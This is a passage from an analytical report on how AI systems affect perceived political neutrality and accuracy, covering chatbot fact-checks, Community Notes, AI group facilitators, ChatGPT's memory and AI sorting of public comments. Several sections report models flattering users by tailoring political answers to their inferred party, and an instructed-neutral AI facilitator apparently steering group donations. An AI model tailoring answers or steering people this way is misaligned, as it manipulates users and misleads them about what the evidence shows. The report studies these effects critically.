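| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
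| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

It made little difference whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics, except that true headlines favoring the other side gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. This fits the finding that a strong warning about party bias removed only 28 percent of ChatGPT's persuasive effect. Most people can evidently learn from an AI they think leans the other way.

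A chatbot can also mislead people. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. The chatbots judged between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, helped by an instruction to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. Earlier models did much worse. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT recognized only 15 percent of true headlines as true, and its help could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

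When people could choose a chatbot, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, so conservatives who chose it got somewhat worse information. Distrust may therefore do more damage by affecting which AI people ask than by making them reject the answers they get.

Merely labeling a source as AI may soften partisan reactions. *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarizes an experiment by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor, published in 2025. Participants read a false social media post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked one of the political parties, then a fact-check that cited either human scientists or AI. When the fact-check cited AI, participants' party had less effect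 on their opinion of it, and they put less trust in false stories that helped their own side.

This advantage may depend on people not associating AI with a party. Unlike Grok, the AI in the experiment had no brand or owner. If more Americans associate AI in general with one side, the label could have the opposite effect.

### Rewriting the news for the other side

AI can also reword news so that people who distrust its source are more willing to consider it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this with the ten MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives had rated least trustworthy in a larger set. One was "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate".

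In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced only the emotive words in headlines, so that "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new headlines no more than the originals. Other conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the new ones slightly less biased, at 59 points out of 100 instead of 63, but a drop that small evidently isn't enough to create trust.

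In the second experiment, the model could change how a headline framed the issue. One reframed headline described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the text below it separated the order's stated aim, to simplify hiring rules, from the harm it might do. Conservatives found headlines like this more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the perspective they presented. The headlines caused no backlash among liberals.

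But the new headline also makes a weaker claim. The original says Trump's action permits discrimination, while the new one says only that someone thinks so, which even Trump's supporters could accept. This may be reasonable for an opinion piece on a disputed policy. But using the same technique on an established fact would produce sentences such as "the vaccine is viewed as safe", which might win trust by leaving out what the evidence shows. We can't tell from Feroz and Kunst's results how much of the gain in trust came from a fairer tone and how much from a weaker claim.

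They also tested whether AI can predict how well its own rewriting works. They gave six OpenAI models the human participants' profiles and had the models answer the same questions. In the first experiment, all six predicted that changing a few words would help, although it had no effect on people. In the second, the models correctly predicted that reframing would help but overestimated some of the effects, and three predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. A news organization that tested its rewrites only on simulated readers might have adopted the ineffective word changes.

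### Accurate notes that X never shows

A rewritten headline can be published immediately, but a Community Note has to wait for agreement. About 13 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, according to Bertani and colleagues. Some of the notes that never appear are wrong or unnecessary, but many are not. Before the 2024 election, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the election. Social Media Today reported that for 209 of them (74 percent), volunteers had written accurate notes that X wasn't showing to all users. The share is probably lower for other subjects, because the election was bitterly contested.

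Some notes fail because too few people rate them. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the algorithm withheld only 1.3 percent of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. In larger simulations with sparser ratings, it withheld more than 40 percent, and more than 80 percent when raters varied widely in how generously they rated. *Two Fault Lines* points out that the problem can be worse in small language communities, which may not have enough raters on both sides.

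More ratings would not help notes that one side rejects. R Street divided the roughly 22,500 AI notes still waiting for a verdict into those with too few ratings and those blocked by the filter for one-sided support. Only 7,040 had too few ratings, which implies that the filter had blocked more than 15,000, or about half of all the notes the AI accounts had written.

During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, posts on X falsely claimed that a challenger had received none of 24,000 votes, and one of the posts got 4.6 million views. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that people and AI accounts submitted more than 50 notes to correct the claim, but none won enough agreement to appear, although they had plenty of ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks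 in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes using data on political divisions in 13 countries, and conclude that this weakness is part of the design. People who want to believe a false claim can effectively veto a correction that needs their approval.

Organized groups can use this veto deliberately. Columbia Journalism Review described a case in which a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy won a "helpful" rating within about three hours. The person who made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals.

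Notes that do appear are often late. They appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts on X, the time by which half of them have happened, is about 6 hours. If reposting slows at a constant rate, the share that has already happened after 26 hours is

1 − 0.5^(26/6) ≈ 95 percent.

R Street found that the median note that reached a verdict did so about six hours after it was written, while a study reported in *'Stuck in limbo'* found that notes took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025. A few very slow notes raise the average. AI can write notes quickly, but this helps only if people then rate them quickly, and in R Street's data AI notes reached a verdict hardly any faster than human ones.

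Writers may also give up if most of their notes never appear, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The paper reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

This drawback is greater where notes replace other checks. Meta writes in *Community Notes* that it uses notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "instead of relying on third-party fact-checking organizations". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called professional fact-checkers too politically biased. There is a case for notes as a response to that concern, since Stewart and colleagues cite research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But a reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is accurate, nobody has checked it, or one side has rejected the correction.

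X could show more notes by lowering its threshold. In the example with 100 raters, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.35 would show note A, which 90 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right like. This would be an improvement if A is a true correction that conservatives don't want to hear, but a mistake if it is left-wing spin. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because the ratings would be the same in both.

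## When do perceived neutrality and accuracy come apart?

An AI answer can seem neutral to both parties even when it is wrong, and readers who can't check the facts can easily miss the error. Accurate answers can also seem slanted, which is hard to avoid when one party has made more false claims than the other. There are real examples of every combination of perceived neutrality and accuracy.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
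|---|---|---|
| Seems neutral to both sides | Most Community Notes that X displays | AI answers that repeated a fake video about a Senate candidate |
| Seems slanted to one side | Notes about the Los Angeles mayoral election that X never displayed | Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era Germany |

The notes that X displays have support from both sides and tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. The Los Angeles notes were accurate too but lacked that support. Gemini's pictures struck conservatives as "woke" and were also historically wrong, so in that case the perceived bias was a useful sign of inaccuracy.

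A fake video that appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated some of the video's falsehoods, and argues that this made them more credible than any social media post could have. Nobody measured how neutral the tools' answers seemed. But people who would suspect a partisan motive behind an anonymous post have less reason to suspect one behind a search tool, and in 2025 American readers had rated Google's models closest to neutral.

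Chatbots often make errors about elections even when nobody has planted false information. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that many of the biased or inaccurate answers sounded misleadingly confident. The study also found that 90 percent of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but this figure is less useful because it combines answers that were wrong with answers that were merely one-sided.

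### Why readers mix up fairness and accuracy

Research on news suggests that people's judgments of neutrality and accuracy are closely connected, so a poll that asks about both may not reveal which AI systems seem fair but get the facts wrong. In 1988, the journalism researcher Philip Meyer proposed measuring how believable a newspaper is by asking about its fairness, bias, completeness, accuracy and trustworthiness, according to Ramos, Tanglao and colleagues (2008). An index like this treats all five answers as signs of one underlying opinion.

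Gaziano and McGrath (1986), in *Measuring the Concept of Credibility*, had already tested whether such an opinion exists. In a national survey, Americans rated the daily newspaper they knew best on 16 qualities. Gaziano and McGrath then used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Earlier studies had suggested that fairness, trustworthiness and accuracy would form separate groups, but all three fell into a single group of 12 qualities. The table shows the loadings for five of the 12. A loading is roughly the correlation between one rating and the group as a whole.

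| Quality | Loading | Rated their newspaper highly |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.66 | 52% |
| Unbiased | 0.66 | 36% |
| Tells the whole story | 0.71 | 43% |
| Accurate | 0.69 | 49% |
| Can be trusted | 0.72 | 51% |

People did distinguish between the qualities to some extent, since more of them rated their newspaper highly for accuracy than for lack of bias. But someone who rated it well on one usually rated it well on the other. This may be partly because people were rating different newspapers, and the fairer ones really were more accurate. People's overall opinion of their newspaper also accounted for only 37 percent of the variation in the ratings, so they may have judged some qualities separately. For television news, the same 12 qualities split into two groups. Still, researchers have struggled ever since to build a scale of news credibility whose parts measure clearly different things.

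People can also mistake a chatbot's agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic chatbot, one that sides with its users too readily, with a less agreeable one. In written comments, 7 percent of the sycophantic chatbot's users described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of the other chatbot's users, a difference that could be due to chance. Users also trust sycophantic chatbots more, according to research cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026).

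In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority couldn't tell the two styles apart. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had diagnosed overfitting, which the participant remained convinced wasn't the problem. Overfitting is when a statistical model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data. The researchers present this as a case of relying on the chatbot too little.

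People can recognize flattery when a researcher asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the typical sycophancy rating for a highly sycophantic chatbot was higher than about 99 percent of the ratings for a less sycophantic one. Falsehood seems harder to detect. People barely noticed it when AI competed with elite debaters, although making AI more persuasive tends to make it less accurate.

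### Groups that liked their facilitator

How people feel about an AI can also be a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 participants, in groups of three strangers, divided $7,200 of real money among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately chose a split among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and chose again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. There is no correct way to divide a donation, so the experiments tested whether the AI steered people's choices rather than whether it was inaccurate.

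In the larger experiment, each of 225 groups had one round without AI, one with an AI that summarized the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. The researchers instructed both AI facilitators to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

| | No AI | Summarizing AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
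| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages written by the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no AI | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. They had little room to, because at least half of the discussions without AI already ended in perfect agreement. Participants nevertheless clearly preferred the rounds with AI. Their most common reason, given in 196 comments across the two facilitators, was that the AI included everyone. Yet participants wrote slightly fewer messages when an AI was present, and the messages were no more evenly divided among them.

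Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". But message counts are a crude measure of influence, because a quiet member can gain influence when a facilitator repeats her proposal. The illusion also appears only in the comments of people who preferred the AI. Across all participants, the average rating for feeling heard was marginally lower with AI than without it.

The paper's questionnaire had no question about trust, so it doesn't support the paper's more alarming claim, that people trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AI steered it. The closest questions were about satisfaction, feeling heard and how well the group worked together, and the rounds with AI didn't score higher on any of them. The claim seems to rest on people's preference for those rounds, but someone can prefer a meeting with a facilitator because it is better organized, without trusting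 the result more.

The evidence of steering is stronger, but the researchers label it exploratory because they didn't plan a large enough study to test for it. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a difference. Shifts as large as the two away from the Global Fund for Women would each arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000, so both remain statistically significant after a standard correction for 18 tests (0.05 / 18 ≈ 0.003). A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses only members' final choices. Each charity came up in about 75 discussions of each type, and the groups that discussed the women's fund with an AI may have liked it less from the start. Comparing how far members moved from their first choices would have addressed this.

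The transcripts suggest that a neutral facilitator could steer a group by repeating what people have proposed, which can make an extreme proposal seem like the natural starting point. In one discussion from the smaller experiment, one member wanted to give two animal charities 40 percent each and an orphans' charity 20 percent, while another had split everything evenly between the animal charities. The AI mentioned the 50–50–0 split in five messages in a row, and the group adopted it. All three members already favored the animal charities, so they might have chosen that split anyway.

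A shift of 5.5 percentage points would move $550,000 in a county budget of $10 million. Residents could watch the whole discussion and see nothing improper, because each summary might be accurate even if the AI steered the discussion by repeating some points and not others.

### Different answers for different voters

An AI can also seem neutral to everyone by telling each side something different. Suppose researchers score answers from −3, which favors Democrats, to +3, which favors Republicans. Because partisans tend to see balanced coverage as hostile, the typical Democrat thinks an answer at −1 is fair, and the typical Republican thinks the same of an answer at +1. If everyone gets an answer at 0, both sides will complain of a slight slant against them. If Democrats get −1 and Republicans get +1, neither side will complain, and users will rate the AI as neutral in a survey.

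ChatGPT does something like this on a small scale. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account sent ChatGPT the same election questions four times, twice with its memory of past conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then scored the answers on the scale from −3 to +3 without being told which ones had used memory.

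*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) found that turning memory on moved answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If the shift was the same for both parties, memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers apart by about 0.20 standard deviations. That gap is small, and the results are preliminary. The researchers asked twice in each memory setting, which let them separate the effect of memory from ChatGPT's ordinary randomness. Memory added roughly a tenth of a point to the difference in slant between two answers.

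Users would find such a shift hard to notice. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and memory mostly changed what it emphasized, without substantially changing its tone or sources. Some shifts were much larger than the average. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democrat.

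Memory can also bring an answer closer to the political center. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. If ChatGPT's usual answers lean left, adapting them to Republicans will sometimes make them more balanced, while adapting them to Democrats will make them less so.

The shift can be far larger when people state their politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and varied only the description of the person asking.

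| Person asking | Questions on which the model answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models' answers went from mostly agreeing with Democrats to mostly agreeing with Republicans when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect, partly because the answers were already so close to Democrats' that they could not move much closer.

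Törnberg and Schimmel propose that some of the left slant in earlier tests may also arise because models give the answers they predict the tester wants to hear. When asked which answer a person they were told nothing about wanted to hear, the models chose the one more popular with Democrats 75 percent of the time. Most also guessed that this person was a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of what someone wants to hear may not be what drives its answers.

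The prompt may exaggerate the effect. It read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model might take as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Multiple-choice questions also force a model to pick a side, while ChatGPT's answers to the Princeton participants could present several sides. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

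Other evidence is consistent with this, but the size of the effect remains unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that in an MIT study of the 2024 election, statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed models' answers to varying degrees. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about whether chatbots are systematically biased or inaccurate.

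### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

An answer can be worded neutrally and still rely on partisan sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan sites that pose as local news, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one such site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

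In Alaska, for instance, American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers can't tell this from the sites' names. In about 13 of the 168 answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Citations normally make an answer easier to check, but these could make a campaign message look like local reporting.

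ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7 of 24. With so few answers from each chatbot, smaller differences between them could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. The audit counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's vote correctly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

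The problem can be avoided. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots also failed less often than search engines, but the test used a different standard for each. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, whereas a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page were false.

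Left-leaning sites appeared in 36 percent of the answers in NewsGuard's audit, and right-leaning sites in 12 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. Even a chatbot that ignored politics might therefore have cited them more often, though a Republican could reasonably see the difference as bias.

### When one party makes more false claims

An AI that checks claims accurately can still seem biased. Suppose it checks 100 claims from each of two parties, and 70 of Party A's are false but only 30 of Party B's. A perfectly accurate checker will flag 70 claims from A and 30 from B, and A's supporters can cite the difference to accuse it of bias. A developer who wants to avoid that accusation might make it flag 50 from each.

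| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 70 | 30 |
| Claims the accurate checker flags | 70 | 30 |
| Claims the balanced checker flags | 50 | 50 |
| False claims the balanced checker misses | 20 | 0 |
| True claims the balanced checker flags | 0 | 20 |

The balanced checker makes 40 errors, and all of them favor Party A. It misses 29 percent of A's false claims and flags 29 percent of B's true ones. Choosing a different number wouldn't help. If the checker flags *q* claims from each party, with *q* anywhere between 30 and 70, the number of errors is at least

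(70 − *q*) + (*q* − 30) = 40.

If party A has made 70 false claims and party B has made 30, an AI fact-checker that flags 30 claims from each will miss at least 40 of A's false claims. If it flags 70 from each, it will wrongly flag at least 40 of B's true claims. Flagging the same number from each party can be accurate only if both have made the same number of false claims.

Giving two sides equal space can create a false balance. Suppose 18 of 20 studies find that a bypass would reduce a town's traffic. An answer that gives one paragraph to a study that found a reduction and another to a study that didn't could be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers thinking that the evidence is evenly split. Both camps might approve of it, since an answer can omit inconvenient evidence and still be on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer would raise one camp's approval without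 lowering the other's.

An unequal count of flagged claims doesn't show whether a fact-checker is accurate or biased. If a checker flags 70 false claims by party A and 30 by party B, it could have caught every false claim, or both parties could have made 70 and a biased checker missed 40 of B's. To know which is true, someone has to know how many false claims each party made.

There is evidence that supporters of the two main parties in the United States differ in how much misinformation they share. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as pro-Biden users. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites, even when only Republicans judged which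 sites were untrustworthy, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar patterns. Reason magazine presented the study as a challenge to JD Vance, who had attributed such disparities to political bias.

Mosleh and colleagues show that a neutral policy could have produced the unequal suspensions, but they don't show that Twitter's policy was neutral. They also rated news sites instead of individual claims, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. A more general objection is that most research on misinformation relies on fact-checkers, journalists and academics to select and judge claims. If they lean left, they may be quicker to notice and reject false claims from the right. Using ratings by Republicans addresses the concern about who judges the claims, but not about who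 selects them.

Community Notes avoids the need for professional judges. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 notes that volunteers proposed on posts by Democrats and Republicans between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts that received a proposed note, and 70 percent of the posts whose note was rated "helpful" by people who usually disagree with each other. The second figure almost exactly matches the 70 to 30 split in the example. The Republican share varied by subject, from 64 percent on the economy to 82 percent on health.

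Volunteers also choose which posts to write notes on, and they often target politicians they dislike. They proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, of which only 13 were rated helpful. But 10.4 percent of notes on Republicans' posts were rated helpful, compared with 6.8 percent of notes on Democrats' posts. We would expect a lower rate for Republicans if volunteers had been searching their posts for minor faults. Democrats also wrote more of the posts in a random sample from X, so Republicans were not simply posting more.

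This is good evidence that the difference is real, but its exact size is uncertain. X withholds many accurate notes, possibly more on one side than the other. The researchers also had to infer people's party, mainly from the accounts they followed. And the result covers only English-language posts from one 18-month period, so a developer shouldn't build either a 70 to 30 split or an even one into a checker. A checker that learned to treat a Republican author as a sign of falsehood might become more accurate on average, but it would wrongly flag more of Republicans' true claims.

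A better measure would start from a random sample of each party's posts, so that nobody chooses which claims to examine. A politically mixed panel could then judge the claims without seeing who wrote them, although many political claims reveal their author's side.

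## What do agencies, legislatures and courts need before AI weighs evidence for them?

AI tools can already sort public comments about as consistently as people do. But the tests behind this claim mostly measure whether a tool applies a list of themes correctly. They don't show whether the list leaves anyone out, or whether the tool represents opposing political sides equally well. The US government has rules meant to keep the AI it buys unbiased, but these apply to the model, and much of the risk comes from how an agency uses it.

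Before a US agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. It estimates that when agencies added a provision to a final rule, they directly adopted the wording of 26 percent of the comments matched to that provision. If software misses an argument in the comments, the agency could therefore overlook one that would have changed the regulation.

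At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is testing AI that summarizes comments and drafts replies, National Law Review reports. The old method was not especially careful either. Contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

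### What reaches the software

Public comment data can contain errors before any AI processes it. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the government's main comment site, could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

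The Internal Revenue Service has received an overwhelming number of often AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules (Cohn, 2026, *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules*). An agency that discards every comment that looks machine-written will also discard the opinions of people who used a chatbot to help them write.

Other comments never become usable text. Spangher and colleagues could process only about 71 percent of the comments they collected, partly because some PDFs were unreadable. Longer submissions often arrive as attachments, so a tool that can't read them may miss the most detailed evidence.

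### Sorting comments by side and by theme

Models are good at telling which side a comment is on. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods stores must stock to accept food stamps. The models correctly identified support or opposition 93 to 96 percent of the time when checked against 150 comments that people had labeled.

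Even a model that labels 95 percent of comments correctly can misrepresent the smaller side. Suppose 900 comments oppose a rule, 100 support it, and the model mislabels 5 percent of each group. It will label 140 comments as supportive, but 45 of them, almost a third, will actually oppose the rule. An official who asks for a summary of the supporters' arguments will get some of their opponents' arguments too.

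The models differed much more in how they grouped comments by theme. When they could name the themes themselves, they produced between 137 and 237 on average, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of themes as

overlap = themes on both lists / themes on either list.

The themes a single model found under differently worded instructions had an average overlap of 0.13, and those found by two different models had an average overlap of 0.03. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because "food access" and "access to food" count as different themes. Still, Mistral, the most accurate model on stance, also found the fewest themes. An agency that chose its software by the usual accuracy test would have picked Mistral, which grouped comments most coarsely, to classify the stance of about four more comments in 150 correctly.

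Agencies can give every model the same list of themes. Najera and colleagues tried this with 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, and the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list suppressed the disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments has to fit into one category. They recommend running several models and sending people the comments on which the models differ. In a trial with 40 comments, the only human reader saw the models' labels and often responded with an interpretation that no model had offered, but a trial with one reader can't show how often other people would do this.

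### How well Consult works

The largest test of a government tool comes from the United Kingdom, where the government's Incubator for AI built Consult to sort replies to public consultations by theme. Consult proposes a list of themes based on the replies, officials edit the list, and Consult then assigns each reply to one or more themes. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the assignment step on a consultation about disability benefits, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 replies.

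The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer thinks a reply is about travel costs and fear of reassessment, but Consult assigns only travel costs, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

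| Comparison | Replies | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. However, reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own and could accept Consult's with a click, so a reviewer who accepted everything would have given Consult a perfect score.

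The comparison between reviewers doesn't correct for this, because both started from Consult's answers. If two reviewers each changed 27 percent of replies at random, Consult would match each of them 73 percent of the time, but they would match each other little more than 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Random changes would therefore make Consult seem closer to people than people are to each other. The real reviewers matched each other 65 percent of the time, so their changes probably weren't random. A better test would have some reviewers choose themes without seeing Consult's.

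Consult did worse at first on replies from an organized campaign. Its F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a second phase with a single reviewer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Experts had revised the themes between phases of the main evaluation, and a similar revision may explain part of the rise. But a jump this large needs more explanation than the evaluation gives, especially since organized campaigns are common in political disputes.

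### Losing the small groups

Reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed, about 27 for every 100 replies, and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly assigned. The government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every reply, which would leave many such omissions in the results. Consult is now running on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

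The evaluation also checked whether the reviewers' corrections changed the order of the most common themes, and found that themes moved by only half a place on average. But this check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of replies to a question. If a question received 100,000 replies, an argument made by 4,000 people could be missing from the analysis without affecting this result.

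Reviewers judged that 4.5 percent of replies, or about 3,200 in the second phase, made a substantive point that was missing from the list. The Incubator reasonably takes this as a sign that the list covered all the common themes, but that is less reassuring to someone who made an uncommon point. The share was about 4.4 percent for both disabled and non-disabled people, and Consult's accuracy was also almost the same for the two groups. The evaluation did not compare results for supporters and opponents of the reforms, which is the comparison that matters most for cross-partisan trust.

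Models may favor certain groups. Spangher and colleagues had models write feedback on proposed US rules and compared it with real comments. The models' feedback overlapped with up to 68 percent of the claims made by government commenters but with as little as 26 percent of those made by labor unions. A model asked to summarize a union's letter, rather than write its own, may still do so accurately. But Democrats have more confidence in unions than Republicans do, so if the same gap appeared in summaries, it could easily lead to partisan complaints.

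### Counting letters or weighing arguments

Once comments are grouped, someone has to decide how much each group matters. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments and focuses on the substance of the arguments. One engineer who finds an error in a safety calculation can matter more than 50,000 people who sign the same letter. But Consult's dashboard shows how often each theme appeared, which encourages officials to think of a consultation as a vote.

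Mass comment campaigns make it a political choice how an agency counts comments. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, many of them from organized campaigns. Software can treat near-identical letters as a single comment or count each one. If one party's supporters send more form letters, counting each letter helps that party and merging them helps the other. Neither method is an error, so an agency can't choose between them by measuring accuracy. It could avoid some suspicion of favoring one party by announcing its method before the comments arrive.

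### The official who signs

Human review is the usual safeguard, but it can mean very different things. An interviewee in Erickson (2026) who handles comment letters said, "I don't use AI to read the letters", and instead uses it as an index to find the passages worth reading. Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check a reply. They spent longer on long replies, so they weren't just clicking, but they were still checking an answer rather than reading to form their own.

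People can also use AI to carry out a decision they have already made. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether individual humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration was targeting such grants for elimination. According to GovExec, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told a panel sponsored by a left-leaning coalition that officials could just as easily discard every comment that mentions race. He was describing a possibility, not something an agency had done. A conservative could have the same worry about a Democratic administration discarding comments that mention religious freedom, and in both cases the model could follow its instructions perfectly.

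Courts provide a check because an agency has to show a rational connection between the evidence and its decision. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told the same panel that this may be hard if nobody can explain how the software reached its results. Sorting comments is an easier case than most, because a judge can see, without knowing why a model misclassified a comment, that the agency never answered the comment's main argument.

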